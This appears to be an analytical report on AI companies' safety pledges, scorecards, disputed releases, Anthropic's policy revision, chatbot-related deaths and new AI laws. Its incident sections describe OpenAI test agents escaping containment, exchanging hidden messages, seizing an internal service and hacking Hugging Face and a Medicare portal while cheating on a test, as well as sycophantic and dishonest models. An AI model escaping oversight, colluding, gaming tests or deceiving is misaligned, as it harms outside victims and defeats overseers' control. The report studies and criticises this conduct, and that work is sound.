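The institute isn't a neutral scorer. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* points out that it has long pressed for aggressive action against catastrophic AI risk and that several of the reviewers share its concerns. Two of the ten information-sharing indicators reward companies for cooperating with the institute, one for answering its survey and the other for endorsing an October 2025 statement it organised that calls for a ban on developing superintelligence. Individual grades are confidential, so readers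 can't see how much the reviewers disagreed.

Mistral told Axios that the index penalises open-weight developers, whose customers can build their own safeguards. This is a reasonable objection to some indicators, such as protection against people removing a model's safeguards, but it doesn't explain why Mistral had not published a framework.

The institute's index and the White House scores rank the companies they share in mostly the same order, with OpenAI and Anthropic ahead of Google, and Meta behind. They differ widely on how good the leaders are, since OpenAI has 83% in the White House scores but a C in the index. Wang and colleagues checked whether a company had taken some step towards a vague promise, while the institute's reviewers judged whether its precautions were good enough for the danger. The reviewers' test is harder to pass and leaves more room for their opinions about how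 great the danger is.

A third scorecard, the Foundation Model Transparency Index, measures how much developers disclose about their data, computing power, models and the models' effects. Researchers based mainly at Stanford University score companies on 100 indicators, but do not assess safety. The average score rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to 40 in 2025. Part of the fall may be due to new indicators and the addition of companies such as Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI in 2025. IBM scored 95 that year, while xAI and the image generator Midjourney each scored 14. IBM had satisfied only 53% of the White House indicators, so a company can disclose a lot about its models and still show limited evidence of keeping a particular set of promises.

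Rishi Bommasani and Kevin Klyman, who co-wrote the White House study, also work on the transparency index and modeled the study's method on it, so the two projects are not fully independent. A more serious weakness of all three scorecards is that companies control most of the evidence. If a developer stops publishing something embarrassing, its score falls for secrecy, but outsiders cannot tell whether its conduct has also become worse.

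### Three disputed releases

Examining a single release can show more about a company's conduct than a score does. *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* describes three releases. Gallagher wrote it for the Midas Project, a watchdog that tracks changes to AI companies' safety policies. The watchdog criticizes the companies but also reports their replies.

In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first model it had classed as having "High" capability in cybersecurity. The watchdog argues that under OpenAI's framework, this classification required safeguards against misalignment, the risk that a model pursues aims its developer didn't intend. OpenAI acknowledged in its safety report that its measures might not appear to meet the required standard. The company replied that the framework's wording was ambiguous and that it had meant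 these safeguards only for models that can also work independently for long periods. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, and Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, both concluded that the wording was clear.

OpenAI may well be describing its original intention accurately, but it also says it has no robust way to measure whether a model can work independently for long periods. On its reading, then, the safeguards depend on a finding that it can't reliably make. When Anthropic faced similar uncertainty in 2025 about whether a model could help novices make weapons, it switched on the stricter safeguards. If a framework doesn't specify what happens when a test is inconclusive, the company decides for itself, at a time when choosing the stricter safeguards would delay a product.

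On 12 February 2026, Google updated Deep Think, a mode in which its Gemini models use more computing power on hard problems. The updated version scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1% for the ordinary Gemini 3 Pro. Google promises in its framework to run new evaluations when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". A spokesperson told the Midas Project that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro and that the existing evaluations therefore applied. The spokesperson later added that Google had run additional evaluations and that these confirmed the model was safe to launch. A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own safety documentation. Gallagher takes this as a sign that the updated Deep Think had been running on an unannounced new model.

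That inference is plausible but unproven. The comparison with Gemini 3 Pro also exaggerates the jump, since the previous version of Deep Think had already scored 45.1%, though an increase from there to 84.6% is still hard to call immaterial. If Google ran the extra evaluations before the launch, it kept its promise to evaluate the model, and its only failure was not telling anyone. Outsiders can't tell whether it ran them, and the spokesperson's first answer gave them little reason to assume it did.

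The xAI case is the clearest because the company set a numerical limit. In its August 2025 framework, xAI said it would not deploy a model that lied more than 50% of the time on MASK, a test of honesty under pressure. A week later it released Grok Code Fast 1, which lied 71.9% of the time. The company said the limit didn't apply because the model was for coding. Gallagher replies that loss of control is arguably a greater danger with coding models, which often act on a computer with little supervision. A later model, Grok 4.1 Thinking, scored 49%, just inside the limit.

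The Future of Life Institute's reviewers want more numerical thresholds, and this case partly supports them. Numbers make a broken promise easier to detect, because 71.9 is clearly more than 50, while the disputes over OpenAI and Google depend on the meaning of words such as "material". But xAI still released the model, and its limit was lenient, since it would allow a model to lie 49% of the time. Someone also needs the authority to hold back a model that exceeds a threshold, and the reviewers found that xAI had no procedure linking a breach to a decision about deployment.

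### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic's change is different because the company openly rewrote its promise and explained why. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, was the first framework of this kind. According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the Centre for the Governance of AI, Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, removed that commitment.

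Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons in its announcement. First, the thresholds were much more ambiguous than the company had expected. In biology, for example, its models passed most of the quick tests, so it could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, but the tests didn't show that the risk was high either. Second, governments had moved slowly, and US policy favoured competitiveness over safety. Third, some of the safeguards for more capable models might be impossible for one company to achieve. Anthropic cited a report by the research organisation RAND, which found that protecting model weights against the most capable state attackers is "currently not possible".

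Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told TIME that "it wouldn't actually help anyone for us to stop training AI models", as quoted by Futurism. The chief executives of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had both recently suggested that no single company could slow down without action by regulators, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

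The most detailed account comes from Holden Karnofsky, who helped METR devise such policies in 2023 and later joined Anthropic to work on its policy. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), Karnofsky writes that Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance of reaching the next thresholds within two years. The old policy would then have required defences against state-backed attackers, and Karnofsky saw no realistic way to build them in time without pausing development, potentially for years.

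Under Anthropic's own policy, declaring that a model had crossed a threshold would force the company to stop while its competitors continued. Karnofsky says this prospect distorted the company's judgement of risk, because staff felt "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems to lack relevant capabilities". He doesn't believe this led Anthropic to make any unreasonable decisions. That assurance is weak evidence because he works for the company. His admission of pressure is stronger evidence because it reflects badly on his employer.

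Karnofsky concludes that the penalty for crossing a threshold should be removed so that staff can describe the risk honestly. Gallagher concludes instead that someone outside the company should decide whether a model has crossed one. Outside judges would relieve staff of the pressure to understate the risk while keeping the penalty, but a company with billions of dollars at stake would then have reason to pressure the judges. The judges would also have to work with the same ambiguous tests.

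Gallagher also cites Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht, who predicted in July 2024 that policies like Anthropic's "can and will easily be discarded once they become inconvenient". Their prediction is better evidence than most criticism of the change because they made it 19 months beforehand, without hindsight. Like Thomas, they expected pressure from investors to outweigh a developer's good intentions.

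Another possible cause was a dispute with the US Defense Department, which was pressing Anthropic at the time to loosen its limits on military use. The headline of Engadget's *Anthropic weakens its safety pledge* links the dispute to the revision. But Karnofsky had been arguing for the revision for about a year, which suggests the dispute was not the main cause.

### Whether the new promise is better

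The old policy did change what Anthropic did. Karnofsky credits it with the company's defences against people who try to trick its models into helping with chemical or biological weapons. Those defences needed cooperation from many teams with other priorities, and a public commitment gave the work enough status to get it. Anthropic says OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months. Both Karnofsky and Anthropic have an interest in the policy's reputation, but Karnofsky also criticises it. He worries, for instance, that its emphasis on protecting model weights drew attention away from more ordinary security work.

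In this successful case, the target was achievable and the burden on the business was reasonable. The pledge to pause would have been a far greater burden, and Anthropic removed it before it could require a pause. Karnofsky doubts that any frontier company would slow down significantly on its own because of such a policy. If so, the old pledge offered less protection than it appeared to, and removing it made the policy a more accurate description of what Anthropic would do. But the removal also gave up any chance that embarrassment would have made Anthropic keep its word, and it fits badly with the Seoul commitment not to develop a model whose risks a company can't keep below its thresholds.

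Version 3.0 kept the existing safeguards against weapons misuse and added a requirement that Anthropic publish a risk report every three to six months. The reports need outside review in some circumstances, but Anthropic said in February that its models did not yet require it. The company must also publish a "roadmap" of nonbinding safety goals and grade its own progress. It now separates what it will do on its own from what it thinks the whole industry should do, so readers can see how they differ.

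According to Engadget, Chris Painter, a director at METR, praised the emphasis on transparent risk reports but warned of a "frog-boiling" effect. Without a fixed line, a company can accept a series of small increases in risk that each seem reasonable. Anthropic had revised the policy four more times by July 2026, according to the version list in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). Some revisions may correct errors or tighten rules, but frequent changes make it harder for outsiders to keep track of what the company has promised.

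Some evidence suggests that the new approach produces results. One roadmap goal was to build an in-house method of finding ways around Anthropic's safeguards against chemical and biological weapons. The method had to match the combined efforts of hundreds of outsiders in the company's bug bounty, a programme that pays people for finding flaws. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* says the company achieved this in October 2026, almost three months early. Anthropic chose the goal and judged the result itself, but it had published the measure of success in advance, which makes it harder to redefine success afterwards.

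### A delay that no promise required

In 2026 the leading developers also began to talk about slowing down together. Anthropic and OpenAI said they endorsed the option of slowing or pausing development, and the head of Google DeepMind said he would support a pause. The Future of Life Institute notes that their support depended on other well-resourced companies, including Chinese ones, stopping at the same time on terms that everyone could verify. None offered to slow down first, and their conditional support is roughly what the race models predict of firms that would each prefer a slower race but fear losing it.

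In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that a commercially driven race to the bottom could make AI's risks more acute and that developers must improve their models more slowly. In November *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) listed voluntary steps that Anthropic was taking. One was to delay the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, mainly to improve its security and alignment. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that no safety incident had prompted the delay. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that the company also paused the general release of new advanced models.

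Anthropic had therefore slowed down alone, nine months after dropping its promise to do so. This counts against the simplest version of the argument from competitive pressure, which holds that no company can hold back at all unless its rivals do. Investors did not punish Anthropic either. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that its shares rose on the news, though one day's share price is weak evidence, and investors may have been reacting to something else in the announcement.

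The delay is also short compared with the several-year pause Karnofsky thought the old policy might require. Amodei calls six weeks very substantial in a race where leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) considers the essay a step in the right direction but argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development and probably an international agreement. Lifland also quotes Amodei's view that stopping or pausing AI development altogether is "both infeasible and undesirable".

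No published rule required the delay, so none determines when it ends. Anthropic will decide in January whether its security and alignment are good enough to start training, and outsiders will have to rely on its account of how it decided.

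## Incidents caused by AI products and agents

When an AI product harms someone, outsiders often learn things about its developer's conduct that the company would not otherwise have published. The most useful facts are whether anyone had warned the company, what it did about the warning, who was harmed and who made the harm public. The best-documented recent cases involve chatbots and agents (models that carry out tasks by themselves, such as by running programs or using websites). Many of these cases concern OpenAI, partly because it has so many users and has published much about its own failures.

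### A flattering ChatGPT update

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and the chatbot became sycophantic, flattering people and agreeing with them too readily. OpenAI later admitted that the chatbot had also fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive acts. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week at the time.

OpenAI explained the mistake in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, published that May. Before the release, some expert testers had said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. But the results of its standard tests looked good, users in a small trial seemed to like the new version, and none of the tests that decided the release measured sycophancy. OpenAI gave more weight to the users' response and released the model, which it later described as "the wrong call". It had also started training the model partly on users' thumbs-up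 and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers.

Users posted embarrassing examples online, and OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April. It said it would block future releases over bad behaviour even if the measurements looked good.

Voluntary correction worked fairly well here. The warning had been vague, the company admitted that it had overruled its testers, and the withdrawal took about a day because ChatGPT runs on computers that OpenAI controls. The case is less reassuring about customers, because users in the trial preferred the worse version, although economists expect people to abandon a product once they learn that it hurts them.

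xAI had to reverse a change of its own that July. Stanford HAI describes how the company relaxed the safety filters on its chatbot Grok, which then produced antisemitic messages and praised Hitler. xAI removed the messages and temporarily suspended Grok's text replies. Critics said that weakening the filters had made the harm predictable.

### Deaths after conversations with chatbots

Several families have sued chatbot companies over relatives' deaths. In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued Character.AI, whose users talk to invented characters, after her 14-year-old son died by suicide. She alleged that the company had designed its characters to draw children into intense relationships without adequate safeguards. The company argued that the constitutional right to free speech protected what its chatbot wrote. In May 2025 a federal judge declined to accept that argument at that early stage and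 let most of the case proceed, including claims that treated the app as a defective product. In January 2026 Character.AI and Google agreed to settle with Garcia and several other families. Google was a defendant because it had licensed Character.AI's technology and hired its founders.

The parents of Adam Raine, who died at 16, sued OpenAI in August 2025. They alleged that ChatGPT had discouraged their son from confiding in his family, and that OpenAI's systems had flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm but no one had intervened. They also alleged that the company had compressed GPT-4o's safety testing into one week to launch before a Google product. If these allegations are true, OpenAI had a warning about this user as well as a general reason to test more carefully.

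OpenAI denied that ChatGPT caused Raine's death. It said that he had thought about suicide before he used the chatbot, that ChatGPT had urged him to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had broken its terms of use, which require minors to have a parent's consent. The last point is the weakest morally, whatever a court decides, because a company that knows children use its product can hardly rely on them to read the terms. On the day the lawsuit was filed, OpenAI had acknowledged that its safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations.

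Seven more lawsuits against OpenAI followed in November 2025, four of them over deaths. A December lawsuit concerned Suzanne Adams, an 83-year-old woman in Connecticut whose son killed her and then himself. Her estate alleges that ChatGPT reinforced his paranoid delusions about her. This is the clearest externality among the cases, because the complaint concerns harm to someone other than the user. *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack* (Lotz, 2026) reports that in September 2026 Florida's attorney general asked a judge to temporarily stop OpenAI from developing its technology further.

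The number of suicides among chatbot users is weak evidence of whether chatbots cause them. About 9 people in every 100,000 die by suicide each year worldwide. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users in October 2025, so at that rate roughly 72,000 of them would die by suicide in a year even if the chatbot had no effect. OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of its weekly users, or about 1.2 million people, had conversations showing explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. Some of those conversations may have helped. Transcripts are better evidence because they record what the chatbot wrote to a person in danger, but they can't establish what that person would have done without the chatbot.

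OpenAI and Character.AI were able to reduce the risk from their chatbots, but they took some of the obvious precautions only after families had sued. OpenAI introduced parental controls a month after the Raine lawsuit, and Character.AI stopped under-18s from having open-ended chats in November 2025. OpenAI also reported that an update raised the share of acceptable answers in difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm from 77% to 91% on its own test.

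### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit security flaws. It had switched off some of the usual safeguards to measure the models' full abilities, and had put the models in an environment meant to be cut off from the internet. The agents got out and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The main source on the incident is OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), which the company published on 26 August with a longer technical report.

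| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 May | During training, an agent leaves the first known message for other agents |
| Late May | An OpenAI team notices an agent exchanging messages, and cases of forbidden internet access |
| 27 June | A security alert leads staff to the test, but they advise that it need not stop |
| 5 July | Staff discover that agents have taken control of an internal service, and take it offline |
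| 7 July | Cybersecurity tests resume |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face's systems |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the intrusion |
| 19 July | A new alert about OpenAI's own network starts an investigation |
| 20 July | OpenAI links its models to the intrusion and tells Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI publicly accepts responsibility |

Hugging Face knew that an AI agent had attacked it but not whose model was behind the agent, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). OpenAI didn't know either. On 17 July it contacted Hugging Face as an ordinary customer to ask whether the intruder had affected OpenAI's data.

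The agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private collections of code, according to OpenAI. They also broke into an application belonging to a customer of Modal, a cloud company, and misused an account at another firm that OpenAI doesn't name. OpenAI's customers lost no data. Most of the harm therefore fell on other companies, though the agents also broke into part of OpenAI's research network.

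### What OpenAI had been told

OpenAI acknowledges that it missed warning signs. It wrote in its blog post that some early signals "should have triggered an earlier response", but in its technical report that they "could have". "Should have" fits the timeline better. Staff saw agents escaping their restrictions more than six weeks before the break-in. Two weeks before the break-in, they traced an alert to the test itself and let the test continue. The leaders who handled the 5 July incident did not understand that agents had been working together, although another team had seen signs of this in May.

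OpenAI also had automated monitors that might have caught the agents. It already used them to read the written reasoning of many of its models during training and when staff used the models for coding, but it did not run them on these tests. OpenAI says that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents reached Hugging Face. The monitors it had in July would probably have done worse, because OpenAI has since improved them using what it learnt from the incident. Even so, monitoring was a known precaution that the company could afford. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, called reading agents' logs "101 of agent monitoring" in Fortune's *OpenAI agents passed secret notes for months* (2026).

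Two employees had reportedly raised this problem months earlier. Business Standard's *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026) carries a New York Times investigation based partly on internal messages. The employees told top executives by email that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. The executives replied that the tests had to move as quickly as possible to release the models on time. According to the employees, the company added no security measures. OpenAI says it is committed to safety and acts promptly on reported problems, according to the summary in The Straits Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026).

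If the newspaper's account is right, the harm was foreseeable, because informed people specifically warned executives who could act about the same gap in monitoring that OpenAI later admitted. The reply about release dates is the kind of evidence that the race models predict, and it resembles the production pressure that investigators found at Boeing. But reporters looked for these emails because of the break-in, so the emails don't show how many other warnings OpenAI heeded.

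Five people said OpenAI staff had also raised more general concerns about the company's security practices before ChatGPT came out in 2022, according to AsiaOne's *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026). These concerns are weaker evidence than specific warnings, since staff at most large companies probably raise similar ones.

Outside investigators did not examine the missed warnings in May and June or the decision to let the test continue, because both fell outside the period they were asked to study. According to *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026), OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, another organisation that studies AI safety, to analyse the agents' behaviour only from 7 to 13 July. The two organisations found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged 70,000 messages and that 700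 of them took part in the attack. For the earlier warnings and the decision to continue, the public has OpenAI's own account and what employees told reporters.

METR nevertheless said that OpenAI's cooperation, which included sharing about 1,300 transcripts with the models' raw reasoning, set "an excellent precedent". Facebook's privacy assessor and those who scored AI companies' promises had less revealing evidence.

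### Remedies and a lawsuit

OpenAI responded by shutting down the model mainly responsible and locking away its weights. It also paused reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error stage of training, on the latest models it intended to release. In late August, its largest planned training run was still on hold. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*, the company also delayed its next model, Astra.

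OpenAI also now requires monitors to read the reasoning of any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack, whenever that model uses tools in training or testing. After the most serious alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. A rule like that would probably have stopped the test on 27 June, when the staff on duty had to use their own judgement. OpenAI is also training its models to stop when a task is impossible. The test's 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and those 198 accounted for 93% of the tasks that agents discussed in their messages during the attack.

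OpenAI took these steps without an order from a court or regulator, and it says they were costly. But it acted only after the harm had occurred, and it could have taken most of the steps earlier.

On 29 September a public interest law group, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, sued OpenAI in a California court. Lotz reports that the group wants the court to bar the company from accessing other people's computers without authorisation and from unfair practices that threaten serious harm. The group accuses OpenAI of "externalizing the harms" of unsafe decisions. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again* that OpenAI says the case has no merit.

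The group was not a victim of the hack, so OpenAI may well dispute its right to sue. The group argues that OpenAI's conduct forced it to divert staff and money to the incident. OpenAI will find it harder to blame the agents, because a law California passed in 2025 prevents defendants from escaping liability by arguing that an AI acted on its own. Alabama's attorney general has also demanded information from OpenAI.

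### A late notice to Australia

An OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government website three weeks before the attack on Hugging Face. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the case from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages released to the Australian parliament. On 19 June an internal agent without the usual safeguards was researching medical spending. It tried and failed to get private data from one Australian agency, then broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance system.

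OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August, after searching through billions of past runs. OpenAI told Australia on 10 September, 29 days later and 83 days after the breach, by emailing an inbox that the agency, Services Australia, keeps for security tips from the public. In the meantime, OpenAI had published its long account of the Hugging Face incident.

The government was slow too. Nobody at Services Australia noticed the email for about a day and a half, and the prime minister's office learnt of the breach nine days after the email arrived. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, disclosed the breach in a speech at the United Nations in late September and told OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that he was disappointed by the delay, according to *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”* (Hollingworth, 2026).

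The direct harm seems small. Coker's *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (2026) reports that the agent reached both public and non-public files. But Albanese said no personal information was believed to be among them, according to SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026). OpenAI also found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records.

OpenAI's delay in telling Australia matters more than the files. OpenAI told Hugging Face on the same day that it connected its models to the attack, but took four weeks to tell Australia. Hugging Face had already announced the intrusion and was looking for the culprit, whereas Services Australia had noticed nothing. Perhaps OpenAI had a long list of cases to check by September. But two cases are enough to raise the suspicion that a company reports faster when someone else is about to find out, and victims who haven't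 noticed a break-in most need to hear about it.

### Anthropic, Meta and a shared supplier

In the weeks after the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic and Meta both said that their models had also hacked real systems during tests before release. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, also reported unintended hacks during its tests of models from Anthropic and OpenAI, according to an article by the news site Transformer excerpted in the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1604* (2026).

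ITPro's *Six things OpenAI learned about AI from the Hugging Face incident* links to a report that "misconfigurations" traced to one outside testing firm, Irregular, led to incidents at all three companies. Outside testers can also make mistakes, which complicates the usual advice to let them test models. Developers' failures are also not independent, because one error by a shared supplier can defeat the precautions of every company that uses it.

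These incidents preceded the White House pledge of September 2026, and the European Commission reportedly plans formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic.

### Why incident counts don't give a rate

The AI Incident Database, a public collection of cases in which AI systems caused or nearly caused harm, recorded 362 incidents in 2025, up 55% from 233 in 2024, according to Stanford HAI. The increase in recorded incidents doesn't necessarily reflect an equal increase in the danger from AI.

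The database's editors review submissions that come largely from journalists and academics, so it favours English-language news and prominent incidents. A monitor run by the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, automatically searches news in many languages and finds far more incidents. It counted 435 in January 2026, more than the database recorded in all of 2025. Both sources show a steep rise, but part of it could reflect growing press interest in AI.

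Incidents also vary enormously in size. The database counts the Hugging Face affair, with its 700 agents and several victims, as a single incident based on 12 reports. Stanford HAI's examples of incidents also include some frauds that the model's developer may have had little chance to prevent, such as the fake shopping websites that criminals built with AI in 2025. Most misbehaviour never reaches the press. In September 2026 Axios reported that leading AI companies were looking into tens of thousands of possible security incidents.

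The databases also don't measure how much AI is used, such as the number of conversations or the hours that agents spend working, so their counts alone can't show how often use leads to an incident. ChatGPT's weekly users rose from about 300 million in December 2024 to 800 million in October 2025. Dividing each year's incidents by these figures gives a fall of about 42% per user. This isn't a good estimate, because many incidents involve other products and an agent can do far more damage than a chat. But it shows that the same counts are consistent with AI becoming either safer or more dangerous per use.

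Surveys avoid some of these problems because they start with a known group of organisations. In a survey by Stanford HAI and the consultancy McKinsey, 8% of organisations reported an AI incident in 2024 and again in 2025. Among those affected, the share with three to five incidents rose from 30% to 50%. This suggests that affected organisations were having more incidents but that the proportion of organisations affected was not growing, although organisations may not notice or admit to every incident.

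### How much companies can prevent

Companies do sometimes prevent or limit harm without a legal order. Anthropic and Meta disclosed their own incidents soon after OpenAI's, which gave other developers a reason to check their tests. OpenAI published details that make it look bad, including the alert of 27 June, but it was under pressure to do so. *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (Forlini, 2026) reported growing calls for disclosure three days after OpenAI accepted responsibility, and Hugging Face published its own technical account four weeks before OpenAI did.

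Tests that OpenAI ran after the attack suggest that developers have considerable control over how their agents behave. In the same security test, a model's tendency to break into computer systems could fall more than 100-fold when it ran with the instructions and software normally used with ChatGPT. OpenAI also ran the automatic reviewer from its products on records of the attack and found that it would have flagged many of the dangerous actions. The company had not used either safeguard in the July tests.

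OpenAI had a reason to leave off filters that block hacking, since they would have hidden what the models could do. But a monitor that only reads a model's reasoning and alerts staff wouldn't have interfered with measuring those abilities, which weakens any excuse that nobody could have prevented the attack.

Developers also control how their models are trained. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were trying to cheat on a test. OpenAI found that probing restricted systems had become more common during a training run that contributed to the main model, and that the training had then rewarded this behavior.

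Some agents, however, took no part in the hacking and wrote in their reasoning that it was unethical. Their refusals suggest that greater ability doesn't inevitably lead to break-ins, and that better training could make restraint more common.

The safeguards around ChatGPT only work while OpenAI runs the model. Frank Teruel of the security company Arkose Labs points out in Axios' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* (2026) that nobody can put filters in front of downloaded copies of open-weight models.

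The 100-fold figure also calls for some caution, because OpenAI designed the measurement itself after the attack, when it knew what to look for. Even a reduction that large leaves some risk. If, hypothetically, agents without these safeguards tried to break into something in one of every 1,000 runs, agents with them would still make 10,000 attempts in a billion runs. OpenAI's search for past incidents covered billions of runs.

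## How AI companies behave when law applies

AI developers' voluntary promises are becoming legal duties. California and the European Union already require the largest developers to assess and reduce serious risks or to publish how they do so, and New York will follow in January 2027. Most of these companies still have voluntary commitments, so their conduct under binding and non-binding rules can be compared.

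### What the laws require

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. It defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, according to the text in AGORA's archive of AI laws (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). The full set of duties applies to frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. They must publish a safety framework, follow it, and summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk whenever they release a new frontier model. Every three months, they must send the state a summary of the risks from models they use internally. The law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do over $1 billion in damage.

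SB 53 regulates honesty more than safety. Each company chooses what to put in its framework and can weaken it later, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. But it can't ignore the framework or make materially false statements about following it. The law also protects employees who work on these risks if they report a danger to the authorities or to certain colleagues. It doesn't protect them if they talk to journalists, although the public learnt of some warnings inside OpenAI from newspapers.

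Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025 on condition that lawmakers amend it. According to the law firm Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), the amendments removed a requirement for a yearly independent audit and a ban on releasing any model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The rest of the act closely follows California's SB 53, but New York requires faster incident reports. Large developers also can't operate a frontier model there without registering with a new state office, which can write further rules.

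The EU's AI Act has applied to developers of general-purpose models since August 2025, but the European Commission could not fine them until 2 August 2026.

| | SB 53 (California) | RAISE Act (New York) | AI Act (EU) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applies from | January 2026 | January 2027 | August 2025; fines from August 2026 |
| Training compute above which the strictest duties apply | 10<sup>26</sup> operations | 10<sup>26</sup> operations | 10<sup>25</sup> operations |
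| Time to report a serious incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in danger | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in danger | "Without undue delay" |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

Illinois has gone further than California and New York by requiring yearly audits by outside firms, according to *Congress must pass a new federal law on AI governance* (Beier and MacCarthy, 2026).

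### What breaking the law costs

Anthropic's sales were running at more than $65 billion a year by August 2026. SB 53's maximum penalty of $1 million is about 0.0015% of that, or roughly eight minutes of revenue. For a company that just reaches the $500 million threshold, it is 0.2%. Because the cap is fixed, it becomes a smaller share of a company's sales as the company grows. When Gallagher criticised it in the spring of 2026, Anthropic's sales were nearing $20 billion a year and the share was about 0.005%.

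Small penalties can add up if a court counts enough violations, as they did for Meta in New Mexico. But under SB 53, a violation is something like failing to file a report or breaking a rule in the company's own framework, and Anthropic would have to commit 650 of them to owe 1% of its annual revenue.

Delaying a model can easily cost a company more than the fine for skipping a required assessment. If a new model would add 5% to the revenue of a company that earns $65 billion a year, each day's delay would cost about $9 million in sales. A company that weighed only the fine against lost sales would skip the assessment rather than hold the model back for three hours. It would have other reasons to comply, since a public finding that it broke the law could put off customers and help the next person who sues it.

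The EU's penalty is much larger, at up to 3% of a company's turnover in the previous financial year. For Meta, which had revenue of $201 billion in 2025, the maximum is about $6 billion. Using the previous year's turnover gives fast-growing companies some protection. Anthropic's revenue in 2025 was only about $4.5 billion, so a fine imposed in 2026 could not exceed about $135 million. On $65 billion of revenue, the limit would be almost $2 billion.

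### Signing the European code

The AI Act's duties are broad, so the Commission published a code of practice in July 2025 that explains how developers can meet them. Signing the code is voluntary, but companies that don't sign must show that they comply in another way.

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral all signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Meta refused, saying that the code created legal uncertainty and went well beyond the AI Act. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, not those on transparency and copyright.

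Whether a company signed the code is a poor guide to what it publishes. Meta refused to sign, but expanded its safety framework before the Commission gained the power to fine. Mistral signed but still had no public framework in June 2026, though it may have given one to the EU's AI Office privately, which the code allows. Refusing to sign also had fairly minor consequences for Meta, because the underlying duties applied to it anyway.

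### Two sets of documents

Five companies published fuller safety frameworks as the American and European deadlines approached, but the Future of Life Institute said these had "weak teeth". Legal requirements seem to have brought the most improvement at companies that had previously disclosed little, but they had a less welcome effect on the company with the most detailed promises.

Anthropic had supported SB 53, and shortly before the law took effect, the company published a separate document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, to comply with it. Gallagher calls the framework significantly thinner than Anthropic's voluntary policy, because it defines levels of risk but doesn't commit the company to particular safeguards at each level. California can penalise Anthropic for violating the framework but not, in general, for violating the voluntary policy.

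Anthropic explained at the time that the compliance document covers what regulators require, while the voluntary policy sets out what the company considers best practice, even where that goes beyond the law. Separating the documents this way is reasonable, but it means that the company with the best grades for safety promised less when its promises became enforceable. Its lawyers would have had good reason to recommend this, since SB 53 penalises companies for breaking ambitious promises but lets them make modest ones. A law that set a minimum standard for frameworks would remove much of the advantage of promising little.

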